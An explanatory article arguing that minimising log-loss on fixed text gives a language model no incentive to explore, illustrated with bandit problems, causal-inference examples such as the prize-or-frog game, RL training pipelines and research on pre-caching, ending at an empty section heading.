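# Why next-token prediction on fixed data gives a model no incentive to explore

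## How does learning from recorded text differ from learning by acting?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers build one mainly by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts an enormous collection of existing text well. Many of these models now also work as agents that search the web, run programs or operate other software over many steps to complete a task. An agent often has to find something out before it can act well. Exploration means choosing an action for the information it provides, while giving up some immediate reward. A programmer who spends ten minutes reproducing a bug before changing the code is exploring. Predicting existing text involves no such choice, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

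### Predicting a record

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Next-token prediction means training the model to give high probability to each token in a recorded sequence, given the tokens before it. One token at a time may sound like a narrow task, but the one-step probabilities multiply into the probability of a whole sequence:

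P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

A next-token predictor therefore defines a probability for every possible document.

The usual score for a prediction is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats. At 0.9 it is 0.11 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Averaged over N tokens of data, the quantity goes by the name of cross-entropy:

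L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and training changes θ to make L smaller. Every x in the formula is a token from the recorded text, and the model produced none of them.

During training, a language model reads the recorded text at every position, whatever it predicted, which researchers call teacher forcing. Suppose the recorded sentence is "The key was under the mat", and after "The key was under the" the model gives "bed" a probability of 0.6 and "mat" only 0.3. The loss at this position is 1.2 nats, and the model's input at the next position contains "mat", because the record does. When somebody uses the finished model, software instead samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the result back in. If the sample is "bed", everything afterwards continues from "bed". Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024),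 in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that debates about language models go wrong when people confuse these two procedures, since each can fail in its own way.

Fixed data, also called offline data, is a dataset that exists before training starts and whose content does not depend on the model being trained. It does not have to be written by humans. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which describes how a university institute in Abu Dhabi built six openly released models, reports using about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. This text is still fixed because the new model's predictions do not change it.

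### Choosing an action

An agent acts on an environment, which returns observations and rewards. An observation might be a page of search results or an error message. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations.

A language model can serve as a policy if some of the tokens it produces count as actions. This requires extra software, called a harness, which passes observations to the model, stores its memory and carries out its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. When the model outputs a command to run some tests, the harness runs them and places the results in the model's input, where the model processes them like any other text.

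The standard simple model of learning by acting is the multi-armed bandit. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes it as a casino slot machine with several arms, each with its own payout. In every round, the player pulls one arm and sees what it pays. The player wants to win as much money as possible over all the rounds but doesn't know at first which arm is best. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the player's problem as balancing staying with the option that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more later.

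*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a machine with two arms to show why a player cannot simply trust the data so far. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. Suppose the player follows a greedy strategy, trying each arm once and then always pulling the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the first pull of arm 2 gives 0, and the player never pulls it again because arm 1 has an average of 1/2. The player then gets 1/4 less per round on average than arm 2 would give, or about 250 less over a thousand rounds. Further play never corrects the mistake, because pulling arm 1 yields no information about arm 2. One or two more pulls of arm 2 might well have revealed the error, but by the player's own estimates, each would have given 1/2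 less than pulling arm 1.

Regret is the shortfall in reward compared with always pulling the best arm. In the greedy player's bad case, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Foster and Rakhlin analyse two remedies, both of which sometimes pull arms that currently look worse. The ε-greedy rule picks an arm at random with some small probability ε and otherwise plays greedily. With a well-chosen ε, its regret grows only about as fast as T^(2/3). The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, which shrinks as that arm is pulled more often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of T, which is close to the best any method can guarantee.

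Foster and Rakhlin attribute the greedy player's trouble to partial feedback, meaning that the player sees only the payout of the chosen arm. If the machine showed what every arm would have paid in each round, the greedy strategy would work fine and the player would have no reason to explore, even though the data would still arrive one round at a time.

Next-token prediction resembles the machine that displays everything. Imagine that somebody wrote down a long session at the two-armed machine as a list of pulls and payouts. A language model can train on this log as on any other text. At a point where the gambler pulled arm 2, a model that gave "arm 1" a probability of 0.9 and "arm 2" the remaining 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.3 nats. It then receives "arm 2" as input, followed by what arm 2 paid. A model that had favoured arm 2 would receive exactly the same tokens. Either one may learn a good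 deal from the log, both about the payouts and about the gambler's habits. But if the gambler gave up on arm 2 after one unlucky pull, then the log holds a single observation of arm 2, and no prediction will add a second. (The gambler's reasons for each pull can also mislead a model about what pulling an arm does, which is the difference between P(y | x), conditioning on a recorded action, and P(y | do(x)), taking it.)

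### How developers train an agent

Developers combine the two kinds of learning, usually in a set order. Pretraining comes first and consists of next-token prediction on trillions of tokens of fixed data. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same kind of loss to a smaller set of demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the model's future tasks done well. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which van Duijn and colleagues say "finds its own data". RL trains the model on rewards for its own sampled behaviour, so this is the only stage where the model's outputs determine what data it gets.

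The order of training stages varies between models. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion, a stage it calls mid-training. It then used RL to train five specialist copies, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged them into one model. Fine-tuning on demonstrations came last, to fix weaknesses that appeared after the merge. Even after mid-training, learning from recorded examples took longer (8.6 days) than learning from attempts (4.7 days, with the specialists training in parallel). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tunes each specialist and then trains it with RL. A single model then generates text and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on that text. An earlier DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, skipped fine-tuning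 on demonstrations, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

All three projects used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task. A checking program or a second model scores each attempt. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it.

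If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO divides each attempt's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, so the successes get a weight of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The K2 Team discards such groups and samples between 8 and 128 attempts per task, depending on the specialist. The method therefore depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the pretrained model already gives to good responses.

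Learning by acting also differs from pretraining in which tokens the loss covers. An agent's attempt mixes tokens the model wrote with tokens the environment returned, such as tool output. Plain next-token prediction on such a transcript trains the model to predict both. In the K2 Team's RL stage, the loss applies only to the model's own tokens, which leaves out about 84% of a typical attempt by the search specialist. The retrieved pages still inform the model's next decision and affect the final score, but the model isn't rewarded for predicting them.

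*DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment that varied only which model produced the training data. In both versions, a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on correct answers sampled for mathematics questions. In one version, the answers all came from the initial model. In the other, they came from the current model, so the data changed as the model did. The two versions performed about equally well early on, but the second later pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. The experiment covered one small model and two mathematics tests, and neither version chose answers for the information they might provide. The result is therefore evidence that a model benefits from data that track its own behaviour, but not that it benefits from exploration.

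### The claim

The claim is that minimising log-loss on fixed data gives a model no incentive to explore. Here, a training objective gives an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve the model's score on that objective. The claim covers pretraining and fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations, but not the RL stage, where a model's behaviour affects both its data and its score.

Although next-token prediction gives a model no incentive to explore, the model can still learn to explore if its training data contains exploration by somebody else. The K2 Team included transcripts of agents at work in its data from mid-training onwards. If an agent in such a transcript inspects a file before changing it, a model that predicts the transcript well must give the inspection high probability. When sampled in a similar situation, the model will tend to inspect the file too. Bachmann and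 Nagarajan point out that a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent any distribution over sequences, so it can represent the distribution of a skilled experimenter's transcripts.

The K2 Team's two mid-sized models, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, had no RL stage, though the team intends them for use as agents. Their fine-tuning data came mainly from two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained part of its skill through RL. If the mid-sized models explore, they may have learned to do so from the outputs of a model that learned by acting.

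An agent that explores well therefore doesn't disprove the claim, and poor exploration is only weak evidence for it. Disproving it would require a model that lowers its log-loss on a fixed dataset by choosing an action to gain information.

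## How does conditioning on an action differ from taking it?

The log of a session at the two-armed machine does not record why the gambler chose each arm. Suppose a casino employee secretly told the gambler before each round which arm was about to pay. The log would then contain only wins, and a model trained on it would correctly predict a win after every pull the gambler makes. Someone playing the same machine without the tips would win less often than the model predicts.

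Conditioning on an action x means updating beliefs after observing it, and P(y | x) is the resulting probability of outcome y. An intervention sets the action from outside the process that normally determines it, and the probability of y is then P(y | do(x)). Next-token prediction trains a model to estimate P(y | x), but an agent choosing between actions needs P(y | do(x)).

### Causal graphs and confounders

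A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow from X to Y if X directly affects Y. In a gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), arrows run from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame to how well the meat cooks. For each variable that has arrows into it, a rule, or mechanism, sets its value from the values of its direct causes.

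Intervening on a variable overrides its mechanism and leaves all the others unchanged. For example, if someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the meat still cooks according to the flame, but the flame no longer depends on the gas. In the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into the flame. The do-operator, written do(x), replaces the mechanism of X with a constant x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered system. Conditioning leaves the system unchanged and selects the cases in which X happened to equal x. Seeing a high flame is therefore good evidence that the gas is on, unless you produced the flame yourself with kerosene.

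The two quantities can differ when there is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the action and its outcome. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. Let u be a patient's age rank, running evenly from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest. The doctors give treatment 0 to patients with u of at least 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if u is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 only if u is below 0.4 − η, where η is between 0 and 0.4.

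When η = 0.1, 40% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1. But the clinic's records show the opposite ranking. None of the patients on treatment 0 recover, because all of them are old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do (0.3 divided by 0.8). A model that had learned these records perfectly would predict the same rates. Its predictions would be right for this clinic's patients, but a doctor who used them to choose a treatment would choose the worse one.

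A randomised controlled trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments at random, for example by coin flip. Doctors no longer choose the treatment, so a patient's age has no effect on which one they get.

### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a game with two boxes to show how a confounder misleads a model that imitates an expert. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert, who knows where the prize is, opens a box. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the number of the box that the player opens, and o what the player finds. The graph has arrows from θ to a, from θ to o and from a to o, so θ is a confounder if the record leaves it out. Three probabilities define the game:

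P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

P(prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

Now train a model on a log of the expert's games that contains a and o but not θ. Half of the entries read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize". When the expert opens box 1, an observer can work out where the prize was by Bayes' rule:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 · 1/2) / (1 · 1/2 + 0 · 1/2) = 1

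To predict what the expert finds, average over the two possible positions of the prize, each weighted by its probability given the action:

P(prize | a = 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) · P(θ | a = 1) = 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

This prediction is perfect as long as the expert is playing. But suppose the model chooses the box. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2 and its choice is a coin flip. If the model then treats its own choice like an entry in the log, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it chose, even though the box contains a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, and it can build up over a sequence of self-chosen actions.

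The correct calculation replaces the expert's mechanism P(a | θ) with one that ignores θ. The choice then carries no information about the prize, so P(θ | do(a = 1)) is still 1/2, and

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) · P(θ) = 1 · 1/2 + 0 · 1/2 = 1/2

The two sums differ only in their weights. Conditioning weights each position of the prize by P(θ | a), and intervening weights it by P(θ). The second sum is an example of back-door adjustment, whose general form is

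P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), summed over the values of z

A back-door path is a route between action and outcome that starts with an arrow into the action, such as a ← θ → o. Adjusting for z works if z blocks every back-door path and the action does not affect z. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that when there are no hidden confounders, it is enough for z to include every variable that the action doesn't affect.

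The formula also requires P(y | x, z) for every combination of x and z, and a skilled expert may never produce some of them. Even if a log of this game recorded θ, it would contain no case of someone opening box 1 while the prize was in box 2. We can work out that missing probability from the rules of the game. The clinic's data has the same gap, since no old patient ever received treatment 1, but there are no rules from which to work out the probability.

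Conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the model sees θ before it acts. The action then gives no further evidence about where the prize is, so P(prize | θ, a) = P(prize | θ, do(a)). The two also agree if whoever produced the log chose actions independently of θ. Then P(a | θ) = P(a), so P(θ | a) = P(θ) by Bayes' rule, and the weights in the two sums are equal. For example, someone opening boxes at random would find the prize half the time, which is how often a model choosing for itself should expect to find it.

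The size of the error depends on how much the expert knew. If the expert opens the right box with probability q, then P(prize | a) = q, while P(prize | do(a)) remains 1/2. A model trained on an expert who is right 60% of the time therefore overestimates its chance of getting the prize by 0.1, and one trained on a perfect expert overestimates it by 0.5. This matters for fine-tuning on demonstrations whenever part of the demonstrator's success comes from information that the transcript leaves out. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small in many domains, because the observations there leave little about the task hidden.

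Even a log that records every variable may not be enough to determine an action's effect. If the player chooses first and the host then always puts the prize in that box, the log looks exactly as before, with θ = a and a prize in every game. But the causal arrow now runs from a to θ, so P(prize | do(a)) is 1. Ortega and colleagues stress that evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal structure.

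### Two models that passive data cannot separate

Would a larger log help? Consider a dataset of pairs, each made up of an action A and an outcome O that take the value 0 or 1. A is 1 half the time. O is 1 in 80% of the cases with A = 1 and in 20% of those with A = 0. Two models of how these pairs arise are:

- **Direct cause.** A fair coin sets A. Then O takes the same value as A with probability 0.8.
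- **Common cause.** A hidden fair coin sets A, and O takes the same value as the coin with probability 0.8. A has no effect on O.

Both models give a probability of 0.4 to each of the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0), and 0.1 to each of the other two. Their log-loss is therefore identical on any dataset, so even a trillion more pairs would not change the odds between them. On data from this source, their loss averages 1.19 nats per pair (0.69 for A plus 0.50 for O), and no model can achieve a lower average.

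But the models give different probabilities for O = 1 when somebody sets A to 1. P(O = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 0.8 if A causes O, but 0.5 if the hidden coin causes both, because setting A to 1 doesn't affect the coin.

A few trials of do(A = 1) separate the models quickly. Each trial that gives O = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of direct cause by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each that gives O = 0 multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If A really is the cause, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

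0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19 nats per trial

Starting from even odds, this typically gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 16 trials and 1,000 to 1 after about 36. If the hidden coin is responsible instead, the evidence builds up in the other direction at about 0.22 nats per trial.

The pairs do narrow the answer. In half of them A was 1, and 80% of these had O = 1, which contributes 0.4 to P(O = 1 | do(A = 1)). In the other half A was 0, and the data don't show how many of those cases would have had O = 1 if somebody had set A to 1. That half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so the answer lies between 0.4 and 0.9. More pairs would make the estimates of these limits more precise but wouldn't bring the limits closer together.

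*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that any association between two variables fits at least three structures: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. If O caused A, setting A would again leave O at 0.5, so trials of do(A = 1) could not distinguish this from a common cause. An experimenter would have to set O and observe A, unless they already knew that A came first.

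A lack of correlation can also mislead. Bareinboim and colleagues describe records in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The treatment may be useless, but the same records could come from a population in which treating everyone would raise recovery from 1/2 to 3/4, because the quarter of patients it would cure never receive it.

Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to imitation learning. They write that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and observations would not remove the difficulty, because the confounder affected the data during collection.

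Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested trained networks in this situation. Xun built artificial worlds in which a hidden variable makes X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raises Y. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were given four records from a world and had to predict Y for several settings of do(X). When the records were ordinary observations, the predictions moved in the wrong direction in 29 of 50 worlds, moved in the right direction in 7, and hardly changed with X in the other 14. A network trained the same way, but given four records of interventions on X, got the direction right in 41 of the 50.

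With two records of each kind, the network got the direction right in 18 worlds and wrong in 19. Removing the observations from the mixed input restored the right answer in 7 of the 9 worlds that Xun checked, so the network could use the interventions, but the correlation in the observations overrode them. Xun picked worlds where correlation and effect point in opposite directions, and errors would be rarer on data where they usually agree. The experiment also illustrates that text recording experiments can carry interventional information, provided the model can tell those experiments apart from ordinary observations.

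### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do-operator, sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what one observation implies about another. Pearl's example is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens if somebody changes something. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, given what actually happened. The prize-or-frog game has a question for each level:

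| Level | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The expert has opened box 1. Does it hold the prize? | 1 |
| Intervention | A player who knows nothing opens box 1. Will it hold the prize? | 1/2 |
| Counterfactual | That player found a frog in box 1. Would box 2 have held the prize? | 1 |

Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised and unsupervised learning at the level of association, and reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. Next-token prediction on a log is also at the level of association.

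The effects of interventions do not determine counterfactuals, just as associations do not determine the effects of interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two drugs. Half of all patients survive on either drug, and half survive without treatment. One drug has no effect, while the other saves every patient of one hidden type and kills every patient of another, equally common type. Randomised trials that compare survival rates give the same results for both drugs. But a patient who died after taking the first drug would have died anyway, while a patient who died after taking the second would have lived without it. Some counterfactuals can still be studied experimentally. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses procedures that sample directly from certain counterfactual distributions.

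### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that there are normally gaps between the levels. Their theorem concerns structural causal models, which consist of hidden background variables with a probability distribution, and a mechanism for each observed variable that computes it from its causes. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that matches the true one on all lower-level probabilities also matches it on all higher-level ones. If intervention collapsed to association, we could work out the effect of every action from a perfect predictor's probabilities.

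The causal hierarchy theorem is that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of having a collapse. The theorem assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. It allows hidden variables to influence several observed ones.

The result has no exceptions for the step from association to intervention. Given any true model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that makes the same passive predictions but a different prediction about some intervention. If the observed variables depend on each other at all, the other model can be one in which a single hidden variable drives all of them, much like the hidden coin above. The step from intervention to counterfactual does have exceptions. For example, if X copies a hidden coin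 and Y always copies X, the lower levels determine every counterfactual.

The theorem is about what data alone can establish, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that causal inference is impossible. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that researchers get around it by assuming the true model belongs to a smaller class, and that how much they can conclude depends on what they assume.

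The most powerful assumption is that the causal graph is known and has no hidden confounders. Passive data then determine the effect of every intervention, as long as they contain all the relevant combinations of values. In the A and O example, someone who knew that A causes O and that nothing else influences both could get the answer, 0.8, directly from the log.

Even when the causal graph is known, hidden confounders can prevent passive data from determining some effects. Suppose a hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome. If the action affects the outcome only through a measured intermediate step that the hidden variable doesn't influence, the effect can be computed from the passive data. If the action affects the outcome directly, it generally can't. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with this second graph and the same passive data, but P(Y = 1 | do(X =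 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for converting expressions with do() into ordinary probabilities. According to Hitchcock (2018), in *Supplement to Causal Models*, two teams independently proved it complete, meaning that the rules are sufficient for every such conversion the graph allows.

When the causal graph is unknown, patterns of independence in the data can reveal parts of it. This requires assumptions such as faithfulness, which rules out causal influences that cancel exactly and so produce no dependence in the data. Even then, these patterns may not determine the direction of the arrows needed to predict an action's effect. For example, a chain from X through Z to Y implies the same independences as the reverse chain, but setting X changes Y only in the first.

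*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that knowing the causal assumptions without the observed distribution also leaves the effects of interventions undetermined. For example, a player who applies back-door adjustment with the right graph of the prize-or-frog game but the wrong P(θ) will get the wrong probability for the prize. What a language model learns from passive data is therefore useful to an agent and can reduce the number of actions it has to try.

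Park and Lee study this saving in bandit problems whose actions set variables in a shared causal system. Before the first trial, the agent uses a causal graph to discard interventions that others match or beat. For every model compatible with the graph, at least one of the best interventions remains. The agent still has to try the remaining ones, because the graph doesn't determine how much reward each one yields.

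## Why does minimising log-loss on fixed data not reward exploration?

Passive data often don't determine what an action will do, so an agent sometimes has to give up some immediate reward to try it and find out. A training objective encourages this only if it includes what the agent later gains from knowing the result. Unlike expected reward over a whole task, expected log-loss on fixed data does not include that gain.

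### Two objectives and their gradients

Let D be the probability distribution from which the recorded sequences come. Next-token prediction minimises the expected log-loss

L(θ) = E_{x~D} [ −Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x_<t) ]

where E stands for an average, x ~ D means that the sequence x comes from D, and x_<t is everything in the sequence before position t. RL maximises the expected total reward

J(θ) = E_{τ~p_θ} [ Σₜ rₜ ]

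where τ is a trajectory, the full list of actions, observations and rewards from one run of a task. The policy and the environment together determine how likely each trajectory is:

p_θ(τ) = Πₜ π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) · p(oₜ, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history before action aₜ, and oₜ and rₜ are the observation and reward that follow it. The parameters θ affect L only through the model's predictions, and the data come from D regardless of θ. In J, θ affects only the distribution of trajectories, so raising J requires changing how likely different trajectories are.

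The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. Training takes small steps along ∇J, or against ∇L. Since D doesn't involve θ, the gradient of L passes straight through the average:

∇L(θ) = −E_{x~D} [ Σₜ ∇ log P_θ(xₜ | x_<t) ]

For J, the gradient has to act on the distribution itself. The identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p turns the result back into an average over trajectories. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's factors drop out because θ doesn't affect them. Rewards that came before an action drop out too, since the action cannot have influenced them. This leaves

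∇J(θ) = E_{τ~p_θ} [ Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ], where Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + …

Both gradients add up terms that make a token or an action more likely, but they weight those terms differently. In ∇J, each action's weight is Gₜ, the total reward the agent received from that point on. If an action reveals something that lets the agent get more reward five steps later, Gₜ includes that extra reward. In −∇L, every recorded token has a weight of 1, whatever came after it.

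Log-loss could include a similar credit if the data depended on the model. Write D_θ for such a distribution and ℓ(x; θ) for the loss on sequence x. Then

∇ E_{x~D_θ} [ ℓ(x; θ) ] = E_{x~D_θ} [ ∇ℓ(x; θ) ] + E_{x~D_θ} [ ℓ(x; θ) · ∇ log D_θ(x) ]

The last term measures how the parameters affect the loss by changing the data. With fixed data, ∇ log D is zero, so the term vanishes.

### The part of the loss that training cannot lower

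Adding and subtracting log D(x) inside the average splits the expected loss in two:

L(θ) = E_{x~D} [ −log D(x) ] + E_{x~D} [ log D(x) − log P_θ(x) ] = H(D) + KL(D ‖ P_θ)

H(D) is the entropy of the data, the loss that remains even when predicting with D itself. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from predicting with P_θ instead of D. It is never negative and is zero only when P_θ and D are the same.

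Suppose 70% of the coin flips in a record are heads. The entropy is 0.61 nats per flip. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which exceeds the entropy by a KL divergence of 0.08. Training can remove this excess by moving the prediction to 0.7, but it can't bring the loss below 0.61. Somebody who controlled the coin could reduce the entropy to zero by making it land heads every time. A model that predicts the record can't change the entropy, because the flips have already happened.

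The KL divergence also splits by position:

KL(D ‖ P_θ) = Σₜ E_{x_<t~D} [ KL( D(· | x_<t) ‖ P_θ(· | x_<t) ) ]

Each term compares the model's next-token probabilities with the true ones after a prefix x_<t, and the prefixes come from D. A sufficiently flexible model can bring every term to zero separately by giving each token the probability it has in the data. A worse prediction now can't lead to a more informative prefix later, because the model's predictions don't affect the prefixes. A prefix that never occurs under D has zero weight, so the loss is the same whatever the model predicts after it.

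### A machine with one uncertain arm

Suppose a machine has two arms. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and both cases are equally likely. Over ten pulls, a player who stays with A earns 6. A player who tries B first earns 10 if B pays 1. If B pays 0, the player switches to A for the other nine pulls and earns 5.4. Trying B first therefore earns 7.7 on average.

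Testing B lowers the expected reward on the first pull by 0.1, because B yields 0.5 on average and A yields 0.6. It also gives the player an even chance of earning 0.4 more on each later pull, an average gain of 0.2 per pull. Over T pulls, testing B earns 0.2 · (T − 1) − 0.1 more on average than staying with A. The difference is −0.1 for one pull, +0.1 for two and +1.7 for ten, so testing is worthwhile only if the player has pulls left in which to use the result.

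Suppose a policy tests B on its first pull with probability p, and afterwards always picks the better arm given what it has seen. Over ten pulls, its expected reward is J = 6.0 + 1.7p, so RL pushes p towards 1. Over one pull, J = 0.6 − 0.1p, so RL pushes p towards 0. The incentive also depends on the rest of the policy. If the policy went back to A whatever reward B gave, testing would give an expected reward of 5.9 over ten pulls, compared with 6.0 for never testing, and RL would discourage it.

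Now train a next-token predictor on written records of ten-pull sessions, each listing the pulls and payouts. What it learns depends on who played.

If the demonstrators always pull A, every record is "A, 0.6" repeated ten times. A model that predicts this with certainty has a loss of zero. A model that gives B a probability of 0.1 at each pull has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats per pull, or 1.05 nats per record. Gradient descent therefore makes B less likely, even though testing B would earn 1.7 more on average. B's payouts are not in the data, so the loss is the same whether B is good or bad.

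If the demonstrators already know B's type, half the records show ten pulls of B that each gave a reward of 1, and the other half show ten pulls of A. The best model gives each arm a probability of 0.5 on the first pull, for a loss of 0.69 nats, and can predict everything after that with certainty. When it chooses the arms itself, it starts with B half the time because it has copied how often B was good, not because it is exploring. If it starts with A, it stays with A and never learns B's type. If it starts with B and gets 0, the resulting history appears in no record, so two models with the same loss on the records can act completely differently. One may go back to A while the other pulls B nine more times. The average reward of such a model is between 5.5 and 6.85, whereas the demonstrators averaged 8.0.

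If the demonstrators always test B first, the model learns to pull B first with certainty, to assign equal probability to payouts of 1 and 0, and then to stay or switch as the demonstrators did. Used as a policy, it earns the full 7.7. Its lowest possible loss is again 0.69 nats, this time because B's first payout is unpredictable.

| Demonstrators | Lowest loss per record (nats) | Model's first pull | Demonstrators' average reward | Model's average reward |
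|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0 | A | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Know B's type | 0.69 | A or B, equally likely | 8.0 | 5.5 to 6.85 |
| Test B first | 0.69 | B | 7.7 | 7.7 |

With the test-first records, a model that gives A a probability of 0.1 on the first pull loses 0.105 nats, the same as a model that gives B a probability of 0.1 on the first pull of the always-A records. Log-loss penalises departures from the record in the same way whether the model tests B when the demonstrator didn't or fails to test B when the demonstrator did. If 30% of the demonstrators test B and the rest stay with A, the best predictor tests B 30% of the time and earns 6.51, whereas RL would push the rate of testing towards 100%.

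A model trained on the test-first records also copies the test regardless of how many pulls remain. If it gets only one pull, it will still choose B and earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. Records of demonstrators who test in long sessions but not in short ones would fix this, if they also stated how long each session was. Without such records, nothing in the loss depends on the number of pulls remaining.

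### Preparing for later tokens

A transformer computes hidden activations, which are lists of numbers, at the position of every token, and later positions read them through a mechanism called attention. Training can therefore adjust the computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones. This could be seen as looking ahead, because it resembles accepting a worse prediction now for better ones later.

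Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this precise. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and treat the parameters at each position i as a separate copy θᵢ. The gradient of the total loss is then

∇L = Σᵢ Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

The terms with j > i train the computation at position i to lower the loss at a later position j. Wu, Morris and Levine use the term pre-caching for cases where this leads the model to compute something that is useless at position i but useful later. They remove these terms from training and measure how much worse the model becomes. In one artificial task, the model had to add up the sines of ten earlier inputs. Normal training reached an error of 0.0074. Without the later-loss terms, the error was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, removing the terms made small language models only slightly worse,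 but the effect was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations also represent squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next. Training to predict the immediate next move had no clear influence on these representations. They arose partly from pre-caching and partly because the network uses the same parameters at every position, so features it needs at one position also appear at others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to find paths hold a comparatively large amount of information about later steps before they output the next one.

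So next-token training does encourage a model to prepare for later predictions, but only within a text that is already complete. The activations at position i reach later positions through attention, but the output at i affects only the loss at i, because teacher forcing uses the recorded tokens as later inputs instead of the model's own outputs. In the machine example, once B pays 1, a model may work out that nine more pulls of B will follow and store this for later use, but it cannot add a pull of B to a record that has none.

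The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) describes pretraining as "consequence-blind" for this reason. A comment on the essay gives the example of a model that reads x, predicts y, and then predicts z from x and the true y. Both predictions use a shared summary of x. If the summary has limited room, training may give up some accuracy on y to improve z. But training rewards the part that turns the summary into a prediction of y only for predicting y accurately, because that prediction is never used to predict z.

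### Cross-entropy as a policy gradient

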